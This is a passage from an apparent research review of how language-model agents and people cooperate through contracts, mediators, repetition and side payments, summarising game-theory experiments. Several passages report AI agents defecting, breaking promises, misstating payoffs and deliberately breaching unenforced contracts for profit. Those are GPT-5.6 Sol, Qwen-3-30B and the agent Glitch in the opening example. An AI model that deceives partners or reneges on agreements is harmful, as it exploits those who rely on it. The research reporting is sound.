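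In a two-agent mining game, Gizmo valued each piece of iron at 4 emeralds and Glitch valued each diamond at 5. They agreed that Gizmo would mine 12 pieces of iron, worth 48 to it, while Glitch mined 6 diamonds, worth 30. Gizmo offered to pay Glitch 10 emeralds, and Glitch asked for 14, wrongly claiming that this would leave them equal. Gizmo replied with 9, which would have given each 39. They settled on 11, so Gizmo ended with 37 and Glitch with 41. Glitch had justified its last demand by the extra effort of mining diamonds, although it had not counted effort when calculating the payoffs.

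## Experiments: language models that negotiate contracts

The reinforcement-learning agents in the previous section needed long practice before contracts helped them. A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and draft a contract straight away. It also has habits from its training, so the payoffs alone may not predict what it will do.

### What models do without a contract

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, an agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares the result equally, so in a group of seven a contributor gets back about 0.23 tokens for each one it gives. Agents can join a group that allows sanctions, where spending one token either gives another agent 1 token or takes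 3 away. Each has 20 more tokens for this and keeps what it does not spend.

The prompts described the rules but set no goal. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in the experiment the researchers replicated, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. Models trained to reason at length before answering gave less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions, which the models without that training never did.

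Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not lead to cooperation and may undermine it. Their results for o3-mini complicate this, because its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort increased. But at the highest setting, which the researchers ran only once, it earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Its contributions should have raised its earnings to about 47.5 tokens, so the losses from punishment exceeded the gains from cooperation.

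Newer models defect whether or not they reason first, at least when they are given a selfish goal. Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot dilemmas. Five of them, including two that were not using extended reasoning, defected almost every time. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public-goods game. It cooperated much more in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but that game was repeated, allowed sanctions and set no goal, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

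### Four remedies on the same games

Tewolde and colleagues then added remedies to these four games:

- Prisoner's dilemma: the background game with 3 added to every payoff, so mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 1.
- Public goods: each of three players keeps or contributes 1 point. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
- Traveller's dilemma: two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that number. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets 2 more than it, and the other gets 2 less. Naming 4 against 5 therefore pays 6 instead of 5, and repeated undercutting leads both players down to 2.
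- Trust: an investor decides whether to hand over more money, while the other player decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the other shares, and 4 if neither does. An investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0, and the partner gets 20.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each combination of models played three times. In the repeated games, there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, and the models saw what happened in the last three rounds. In the games with reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

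Each player proposed a contract, which was a set of payments that depended on the actions taken. The players then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. The players chose mediators in a similar way.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

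| Remedy | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

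Contracts had the best average mainly because they worked so well with three players. A mediator did almost as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better than contracts in the trust game.

### How a mediator works

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the decision to it. The players know its plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are then:

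| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse for Row than defecting, and it is better if Column delegates too. The mediator needs no money and imposes no fines, but the players must trust it to follow its plan. Because it cannot move points between players, it cannot compensate a player who loses under the best joint action.

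In the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, between 80% and 89% of the mediators the models proposed made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, even when delegating was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice and then picked an action at random to remain unpredictable.

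### Why the theorem did not predict the gaps

Tewolde and colleagues' theorem, described in the background section, shows that each remedy can support mutual cooperation in equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that players will reach such an equilibrium. To do so, six different models have to find plans that fit together, without any prior agreement.

Contracts make cooperation much easier. In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. Once players have accepted such a contract, they don't have to predict what the others will do. The group also needs only one player who can propose a good contract, because the rest only have to recognise it. At least one proposal usually won every player's approval.

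When a game is repeated, each model has to work out how to respond to the others' past actions, as the folk theorem requires. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public-goods and traveller's games, before any other player had defected.

Reputation is harder still, because a player who sees that a partner defected has to judge whether the partner was selfish or was punishing somebody else. The fuller record should help with this, but the models cooperated less when they had it. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The theory is also weaker for reputation, because the theorem covers only complete histories. For histories of a few rounds, the paper proves only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on empty threats.

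The remedies rank differently in Stag Hunt, where a player only needs to be confident that the other will cooperate. Out of a possible 5 points, players averaged 3.7 with no remedy, 4.3 with contracts, 4.8 with repetition and between 4.9 and 5.0 with the two forms of reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B scored barely higher with contracts than without them. A contract adds a proposal, a vote and a new set of payoffs to a game that doesn't need them, which may have confused the weaker models.

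These games are very small. No player has more than four actions, the prompt lists every payoff, and the contract collects every payment automatically. A model negotiating a real agreement would first have to work out what the payoffs are and what an enforcer could observe.

### When better-paid models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also asked what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of a calculation in which a model's share grows when it earns more than the others against the current mix. The population's average payoff changed as follows:

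| Remedy | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The occasional cooperator earns the least and disappears when there is no remedy. Once a remedy is added, the models that decline are those that refuse good contracts, fail to delegate or provoke retaliation. In one run of the public-goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest earnings and finished with the second-lowest, because its early earnings had depended on a mix of opponents that later changed.

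This suggests that much of the original gap between the remedies came from the weaker models' mistakes. But the calculation reuses the payoffs from games already played, so no model learns a new way to exploit the others. The researchers could not apply it to reputation, where a model's payoff depends on a series of partners.

### Who earned the most

The averages hide large differences between the models:

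| Model | No remedy | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

Contracts raised every model's payoff but widened the gap between the highest and lowest earners from 0.28 to 0.69. Payments between players explain only part of this, because the gap was almost as wide with a mediator, which cannot make payments. A score above 1 means that a model got more than its payoff from mutual cooperation, at another player's expense.

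Claude's low score comes from the public-goods game alone. It scored between 0.81 and 0.89 in the other three games, but in this one it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 in the same game, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Both averages have wide margins of error (±0.62 for Claude), so a few contracts with very large payments may explain them. The game doesn't limit payments, so signing one bad contract can lose a player more points than many rounds of being exploited. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

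### A board game with promises

The experiments in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* use a longer game called CT-Bench, in which models must plan a route as well as bargain. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the same colour as the square. Red has 14 red chips and 2 green ones, while Blue has 14 blue and 2 green. A player gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip if it reaches the goal, and nothing otherwise. The shortest route takes six steps, so a player who gets there using only its own chips can finish with 70 points.

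There are 80 boards of three types. On 20 of them, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips directly. They promise to pay for each other's later steps and can break the promise when the time comes. The researchers tested three kinds of contract on top of this, which the players could negotiate for up to eight turns before moving:

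- Tile contracts list the squares that each player will pay for. A judge, the language model Qwen-3-235B, turns the conversation into a structured list, and both players must confirm it. The game then transfers the chips automatically. A player who has run out of the promised chips immediately gets a score of 0.
- Natural-language contracts cover the same kind of promise, but the conversation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it at every move to decide whether it applies.
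- Points contracts specify how many points, up to 20, each player will give the other on reaching the goal.

A player cannot choose to break a tile contract, so the penalty only deters it from promising chips it will not have. The points it loses do not go to the other player. With natural-language contracts, the judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves.

Six models each played against a copy of themselves, under instructions to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. The averages across all boards were:

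| Contract | Talks that ended in agreement | Games in which both finished | Share of the highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 0.77 |
| Points | 92% | 62% | 0.78 |
| Natural language | 87% | 57% | 0.75 |
| Tile | 80% | 79% | 0.89 |

Tile contracts helped the most, but players failed to agree on them more often than on any other type. Claude Haiku 4.5 signed only 54% of them, but without a contract it was the most reliable model, breaking 1% of its promises, while Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

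On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a tile contract and 46% with a natural-language contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed 4 between them, so they had to make more deals during play. With natural-language contracts they proposed only half as many, and when they turned down a deal they usually gave the contract as the reason. An incomplete contract can therefore lead to worse results than no contract if the parties think it is complete.

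Contracts matter less when neither side has to go first. In a second version of the game, where players swapped chips on the spot, tile contracts raised the share of the highest possible total only from 0.81 to 0.84. In the version where players relied on promises, tile contracts raised it from 0.77 to 0.89.

### When one player can finish alone

The 40 unequal boards test what happens when one player has a much better fallback than the other. Suppose Red can finish alone with 70 points, while Blue needs one red chip to finish and scores 0 without it. If Red supplies it, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75. The surplus is 70 points, and Red should ask Blue for more than 5 points as compensation.

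Tile contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. This reverses the theoretical result for a strong proposer, even though Red also opened the negotiation. In 49% of cases, the contract had each player pay for the same number of squares. Such a contract looks fair, but in the example it gives Blue the whole surplus. If each player pays for one of the other's steps, both finish with 70, which is what Red could have got alone. Red may even lose, because it benefits from Blue's chips only if it changes its route to cross blue squares. The researchers suggest the models failed to spot such routes.

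Points contracts were more lopsided, and on 39% of the unequal boards only one player stood to receive anything. Ultimatums worked well for Red, which gained an average of 7.4 points from the terms when it used them. GPT-4.1 negotiated a net 12.9 points as Red when it could see the other player's position and chips, but only 5.1 when it could not.

Good terms did not always produce good results, because a points contract rewards Red for helping but does not require Red to hand over any chips. On these boards, no game without a contract left both players better off than they would have been alone. The models signed contracts readily, but only 6% to 10% of games with one had that result, depending on the kind of contract.

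Most of these figures come from a single game per model, board and contract type. The researchers repeated the GPT-4.1 games five times and found the same ranking of contracts. Red always spoke first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a better fallback from the advantage of going first. In points contracts, Red got around 60% of the negotiated points even when neither player had the stronger position.

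### Stronger models against weaker ones

Games between copies of one model cannot show what happens when one negotiator is more able. The CT-Bench researchers therefore also paired GPT-4.1 with the weaker Qwen-3-30B on boards where each player needed the other. Average scores were:

| Who moves first | GPT-4.1, no contract | Qwen-3-30B, no contract | GPT-4.1, tile contract | Qwen-3-30B, tile contract |
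|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 54.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3.2 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 65.2 |

Without a contract, the weaker model scored higher than GPT-4.1. When it moved first, it used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and kept only 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. A tile contract raised both models' scores, and GPT-4.1 gained more because it no longer had to rely on its partner to keep promises.

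Tile contracts lowered the combined score of GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5, which kept every promise, from over 130 to about 120. Haiku's score barely changed, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 10 points. Contracts therefore do little to help a pair that already cooperates, and a poorly chosen one can lower the pair's score.

Ability has a clearer effect when the only question is how to divide the gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports on 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller. When GPT-5.2 faced the smaller GPT-5-mini, it got about 65% of the surplus as seller and 52% as buyer, an average of 59%. As seller, it got better terms by holding out longer. Models from different companies did not rank so simply. Among the flagship models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as buyer and 48% as seller, while Alibaba's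 Qwen3-Max got only 27% as seller.

Weaker models also signed contracts that lost them money, although the prompt told them not to. In the least capable of three tiers, 19.2% of negotiations ended with a contract that gave one side a negative expected profit, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top one. Two older models without reasoning accounted for nearly all of these contracts. The single-proposer theorem assumes that an agent refuses any offer worse than its fallback, and these models violate that assumption.

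In two experiments, what a model gained depended more on its bargaining habits than on the strength of its position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate a price, varying their alternatives to a deal and the time pressure on them. Sellers with a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when their position was strong than when it was weak. Similarly, Red failed to profit from its better fallback in CT-Bench.

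### Newer models and contracts that nobody enforces

More recent models negotiate well in simple conditions but often break their agreements. Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated catering business and instructed them to maximise their own earnings. A customer and a supplier agree on an unenforced contract that covers prices, deliveries and payments, then alternate between payment and production for 11 weeks.

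The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When prices and deliveries were predictable, some of the contracts were as good as any that both sides could have reached. In one environment with high uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models added clauses for what to do if something went wrong only when the prompt suggested it.

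To test whether the models would honour contracts, the researchers gave them ready-made ones and paired them with a program that complied until the other side broke the agreement. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. The supplier had no later week in which to respond, which is the weakness of a repeated game with a known end. As suppliers, the three models broke the contract in 16% to 42% of games. The models were no more reliable when the contracts were easier to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

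GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from its breaches, finishing with 366 points as a customer, while a customer program that kept its word finished with 344. This is consistent with the success of contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' games, because payments there were automatic.

Breaches fell sharply, to between 3% and 13% of games, when the prompt forbade the models to break the contract first or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. Earnings also fell, and suppliers earned much less than the program that kept its word. Sajja and colleagues warn that users may therefore prefer agents that break agreements, leaving outside institutions to make contracts reliable.

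## Experiments: people who can pay each other to cooperate

Economists have tested side payments on people since the early 1980s, usually with students playing for small sums. In the first tests, one person made a choice that affected two people, and the two could agree on a payment beforehand. Charness and colleagues report that these pairs generally reached effective contracts. A prisoner's dilemma is harder because two payments have to be right at once.

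### Offers to pay for cooperation

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, ran the first experiment on Varian's compensation mechanism in a prisoner's dilemma. Players made binding offers to pay each other for cooperating, then played a game with slightly unequal payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
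| **Player 1 defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Whatever the other player does, player 1 gains 3 by defecting and player 2 gains 4. The theory therefore predicts that player 1 will offer 4 and player 2 will offer 3, the smallest amounts that cancel these gains. If offers must be whole numbers, offers of 5 and 4 are also an equilibrium, and they make cooperating strictly better than defecting for both players.

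Cooperation rose from 26% without offers to 50% with them, a large effect but well short of the full cooperation that the theory predicts. Andreoni and Varian also found that players' tastes for fairness interact with the incentives, and the payoffs suggest one reason. Under either pair of predicted offers, mutual cooperation gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 5 and 8, compared with 6 and 7 if neither pays. Player 1 already earns less and has to pay more, because player 2 is more tempted to defect. A player who dislikes inequality might therefore offer too little, even when a larger offer would increase their own earnings.

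Charness and colleagues tested the same mechanism on three other games. They recruited 144 students, mostly with high grades, and had each play 25 rounds with changing partners. Two thirds of them could offer payments. The first game's payoffs are four times those of the unequal game in the section on power.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40, 52 | 32, 52 | 44, 36 |
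| Only player 1 defects | 52, 8 | 40, 8 | 52, 0 |
| Only player 2 defects | 8, 60 | 4, 60 | 8, 44 |
| Both defect | 28, 24 | 20, 24 | 32, 28 |
| Cooperation without payments | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation with payments | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |

Payments at least tripled cooperation in every game. The effect was smallest in Game 3, where moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises welfare by 20, compared with 40 in the other two games.

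### Which payments worked

In all three games, fear is greater than greed: a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. A payment can therefore be large enough to remove greed but too small to remove fear. Suppose that in Game 1, player 1 offers 12 and player 2 offers 16:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
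| **Player 1 defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

The game is now a Stag Hunt, in which each player should cooperate only if the other is likely to. If $H$ is the payment that player 1 would receive for cooperating, and $p$ is the probability that player 2 cooperates, player 1 does better by cooperating when

$$p > \frac{20 - H}{8}$$

At a payment of 12, which only just cancels greed, player 1 is indifferent if player 2 is certain to cooperate and otherwise does better by defecting. At 16, player 1 should cooperate if it thinks player 2 is more likely than not to do so. Above 20, it should cooperate whatever it expects player 2 to do.

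The students followed this pattern. They cooperated least when mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium under the payments. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when at least one payment only just cancelled greed, and another 18 to 38 points higher when both payments were above that minimum. Learning agents face the same calculation, so if a payment removes only greed, the outcome still depends on where they start.

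Fairness mattered too, although in a limited way. Charness and colleagues looked at payments that could support mutual cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and sorted them by their effect on the gap between the players' payoffs:

| Effect of the payments | Both cooperated, Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened the gap | 40% | 47% | 23% |
| Left it unchanged, because the payments were equal | 77% | 67% | 35% |
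| Narrowed the gap | 52% | 61% | 32% |

Equal payments worked best, though in Game 1 that figure comes from only 22 cases. If the students had simply wanted equal payoffs, the bottom row should have the highest figures. Payments that narrowed the gap in payoffs made the player who gained from the narrowing about 21 percentage points more likely to cooperate, and had no significant effect on the player who lost. The students also responded to how much they would receive but not to how much they would pay. A reward maximizer would do the same, because by the second stage its own offer no longer affects which action is better for it.

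### Unequal people who cannot pay each other

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied what inequality does to repeated cooperation when there are no side payments. In each round of their public-goods game, player $i$ receives an endowment $e_i$ and contributes a fraction $x_i$ of it. The game multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity $r_i$ and shares the total equally among the $n$ players:

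$$u_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j x_j e_j + (1-x_i)\,e_i$$

Each $r_i$ is between 1 and $n$, so contributing always raises welfare but costs the contributor more than it returns. If $\gamma$ is the probability of another round, full cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if every player with an endowment satisfies

$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j e_j \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{r_i}{n}\right) e_i$$

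The right side is what player $i$ gains by keeping its endowment this round. The left side is what it can expect to lose next round if the others stop contributing. A player who holds nearly all the money gains a lot by keeping it and loses little if the others stop contributing, so extreme inequality rules out cooperation.

When players differ in productivity, however, unequal endowments work better. The less productive player gets less back from each contribution and so is more tempted to defect. Giving that player a smaller endowment reduces the temptation and puts more of the money in the hands of the player whose contributions produce more.

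Hauser and colleagues tested this with 436 people recruited online and analyzed the 203 pairs who finished. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and from the 20th on, each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. The thresholds below follow from the condition above.

| Condition | Endowments | Productivities | Payoff to each if both give everything | Lowest γ for full cooperation | Most common pair of contributions |
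|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 80 | 0.25 | 57% of rounds |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 80 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Unequal productivity | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 80 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Aligned | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 87.5 | 0.23 | 58% |
| Misaligned | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 72.5 | none | 16% |

In the three conditions with a threshold below one half, the most common outcome was for both players to give everything. In the other two, contributions were lower and more varied. The aligned condition produced the most welfare, and its poorer player still earned about as much as the players with equal endowments and unequal productivity. In the misaligned condition, the richer player often gave only as many tokens as the poorer one. In 12.4% of rounds both gave 25 tokens, which was the poorer player's whole endowment but only a third of the richer player's.

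Side payments could solve the problem in the misaligned condition. If both players give everything, each gets 72.5. This is far more than the poorer player's endowment of 25 but slightly less than the richer player's 75, so repeating the game cannot make full cooperation worthwhile for the richer player. If the poorer player also paid the richer one just over 2.5 per round, both would be better off than if neither contributed. An enforced contract could include this payment, but the players in Hauser and colleagues' experiment had no way to make it.

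*The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital* (2023) reviews many experiments and finds compelling evidence that inequality undermines trust and discourages cooperation. This is compatible with Hauser and colleagues' experiment, in which unequal endowments alone also reduced cooperation. Inequality helped only when it offset a difference in productivity, so an outsider who wanted to use it to increase cooperation would have to know how productive each person was.

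These findings probably apply to learning agents, because Hauser and colleagues based their predictions on simulated agents that had no concept of fairness. Each agent occasionally compared its strategy with a random alternative and tended to switch if the alternative earned more. The simulations correctly predicted that, compared with unequal productivity alone, aligned inequality would raise welfare and misaligned inequality would lower it.

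### When one person divides the gains

A different kind of inequality arises when one person controls the proceeds. Casari and Cason (2007), in *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation*, paired a "strong" player with a "weak" one. Each player chose high or low effort, at the same time as the other. If both chose high effort, they produced 60 francs (an experimental currency), and the strong player decided how to divide them. If both chose low effort, each got 10. If only one chose high effort, that player got nothing and the other got 10.

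The 144 students played ten rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. Casari and Cason assigned 48 of them to each of three versions. In the first, the strong player could not communicate. In the second, the strong player announced a division but could change it afterwards. In the third, the announced division was binding.

| | No announcement | Promise | Binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose high effort | 18% | 36% | 60% |
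| The same, in the last three rounds | under 6% | 25% | nearly 70% |
| Only one chose high effort | 51% | 47% | 33% |

Unenforced promises doubled the rate of joint effort, but the effect faded over the rounds, while binding contracts became more effective as players gained experience. Strong players promised an equal split 60% of the time. When they chose the actual division, they kept their promise exactly in 43 of 174 cases and paid less in 128, including 77 in which they paid nothing.

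The strong players did not use the binding contract to take everything they could. A weak player who cares only about money and is sure that the strong player will make an effort should accept anything above 10, which would leave the strong player with almost 50. In fact, the share of offers between 20 and 30 rose from 57% in the first three rounds to 72% towards the end. Strong players earned 54% of all the money under binding contracts and 67% under promises. (These shares include rounds in which both players got 10, which pull the figures towards one half.)

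Self-interest, as well as fairness, could explain such offers. If the contract gives the weak player $x$, high effort benefits that player only if the probability that the strong player also makes a high effort is at least $10/x$. An equal split requires a probability of one third, while an offer of 15 requires two thirds. A strong player who wants effort from a cautious partner therefore has a selfish reason to offer more than the minimum. The same would be true of two learning agents that still had to coordinate their actions after signing such a contract.

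### Refusing an unfair offer

Before this game, the same students played an ultimatum game, which removes the coordination problem. The strong player proposed a division of 60 francs, and the weak player stated in advance the smallest amount they would accept. If the offer was below that amount, the strong player got nothing and the weak player got 10 francs.

A weak player who cared only about money would have accepted anything above 10. Weak players demanded 27 on average, and the most common demand was exactly half the money, which 29 of the 72 made. Offers averaged 28.2, and 16 of the 72 pairs ended in rejection. Casari and Cason caution that some players may have rejected offers because they were confused, since three demanded almost the whole sum.

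Inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed as a model of people, accounts for demands of this size. With the weights that Casari and Cason use for fair-minded people, $\alpha = 2$ for being behind and $\beta = 0.6$ for being ahead, rejecting is worth $10 - 0.6 \times 10 = 4$. An offer of $x$ leaves the weak player $60 - 2x$ behind, so it is acceptable only if

$$x - 2(60 - 2x) \ge 4, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad x \ge 24.8$$

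The strong players made their offers more from fear of rejection than from generosity. In a third game, the weak player could entrust 10 francs to the strong player, who would then have 60 francs to divide and could keep them all. The strong players returned an average of 7.4 francs, compared with the 28.2 they had offered when the weak player could refuse, and 43 of the 72 returned nothing.

People's willingness to lose money by refusing a low offer is the clearest difference between them and the agents in the theory. The single-proposer theorem assumes that the other agents accept anything slightly better than their fallback payoffs. In a single encounter, a pure reward maximizer would accept 11 francs out of 60, and a proposer that learned from experience with such agents would eventually offer little more. Being willing to refuse protects people from such offers, even when they will never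 meet the proposer again. A reward maximizer has a reason to refuse only if refusing will improve later offers, as in the discussion of extortion. Designers can add a dislike of inequality to an agent's reward, but experiments by Demir and colleagues showed that this can backfire when the agents' rewards are on different scales.

Studies of human bargaining therefore give too optimistic a picture of how learning agents would divide a surplus. They may also underestimate how often agents would reach agreement, because agents that accept any gain would have accepted the offers that people rejected here.

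### Can incentives crowd out goodwill?

Some economists object that explicit incentives can displace cooperation that people would have offered freely. A payment or fine appeals to self-interest and may signal distrust. In *Do Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation?*, Fehr and Gächter found this effect so strong that incentive contracts produced less total surplus than contracts without incentives. The people offering the contracts still preferred the ones with incentives because they kept a much larger share of the smaller total.

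Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, partly replicated this line of work in eight experiments with 500 Swiss students. An employer offers a wage and states a desired level of effort from 1 to 20. The worker can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing, or accept it and choose any level. Each unit of effort is worth 35 to the employer, and each unit above the first costs the worker 7. Under a "trust" contract, the worker gets the wage regardless of effort. Under an incentive contract, the employer can add a fine of up to 80 for falling short of the desired level, or a bonus of up to 80 for reaching it. Level 12 costs the worker 77 and level 13 costs 84, so incentives can enforce at most level 12.

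When partners changed every round, average effort in each phase of ten rounds was:

| Order of contracts | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust throughout | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Incentives, then trust | 6.3 | 1.8 | – |
| Trust, incentives, trust | 5.3 | 7.7 | 3.0 |

Workers put in more effort while they had incentives, but after losing them, they put in less than if they had never had them. The drop was significant for workers who started with incentives, but not for those who had trust contracts first. When a contract made a particular level of effort worthwhile, workers gave nothing extra. They chose exactly that level in about three quarters of cases and the minimum in most of the rest.

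Workers may have chosen the minimum to punish a poor offer. With a bonus of 80 for reaching level 12, a worker who does the minimum instead loses only 3, while the employer loses 305. When an incentive barely covers the cost of effort, the worker therefore gives up very little by retaliating.

Among pairs who stayed together, effort was much higher, and incentives did not raise it significantly. In the final phase, effort averaged 12.6 for pairs who had experienced incentives and 16.9 for those who had used only trust contracts. An earlier analysis of the same experiments, *Performance Incentives and the Dynamics of Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kessler and Königstein, 2008), reported instead that incentives had no lasting harmful effect in repeated relationships. The conclusions differ because the earlier analysis compared lasting pairs with strangers. The later one compared them with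 lasting pairs who had never used incentives, which is the better test of what incentives do.

Calling an incentive a fine rather than a bonus may not make a difference. Gächter and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which bonuses led to more effort than equivalent fines. The 2008 analysis found a slightly larger lasting drop after fines, at the edge of statistical significance ($p = 0.059$), but the 2025 analysis found no consistent effect of framing. For a reward maximizer, fines and bonuses are equivalent if the wage is adjusted to match.

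Casari and Cason's binding contracts were also explicit, yet they worked well. One likely reason is that their contract could support the best outcome, whereas Gächter and colleagues' incentives could enforce only 12 of the 20 effort levels and left the rest to goodwill. Crowding out is therefore mainly a concern when a contract is incomplete.

Independent learners that meet as strangers have no goodwill that incentives could reduce. In Gächter and colleagues' game, a worker that maximized its own reward would choose the minimum effort under a trust contract, producing a surplus of 35. The best incentive contract would raise the surplus to 343, out of a possible 567. This is less clear for language models, because some that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested contributed generously without any goal or incentive.

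Part of the effect could still appear in agents without social motives. After a phase of incentives, employers offered lower wages, partly in response to workers' earlier effort, and workers responded to lower wages with less effort. Learning agents that had cooperated only under a contract might similarly cooperate less and less once it ended, because they would not have practiced rewarding each other's cooperation without it.

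## Enforcement in practice: who checks, who collects and who is harmed

In the experiments where contracts worked best, a computer program knew the terms, saw every action and changed the agents' rewards automatically. Outside a simulation, a court, a company or another program has to do this work. To do it properly, an enforcer needs:

- a record of the terms
- evidence of what each side did
- an identifiable party that owes something
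- assets to collect from that party
- no stake in the result

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Suppose a restaurant's software agent makes this deal with a farm's agent, and the peas are worth $260 to the restaurant.

### What the agents agreed

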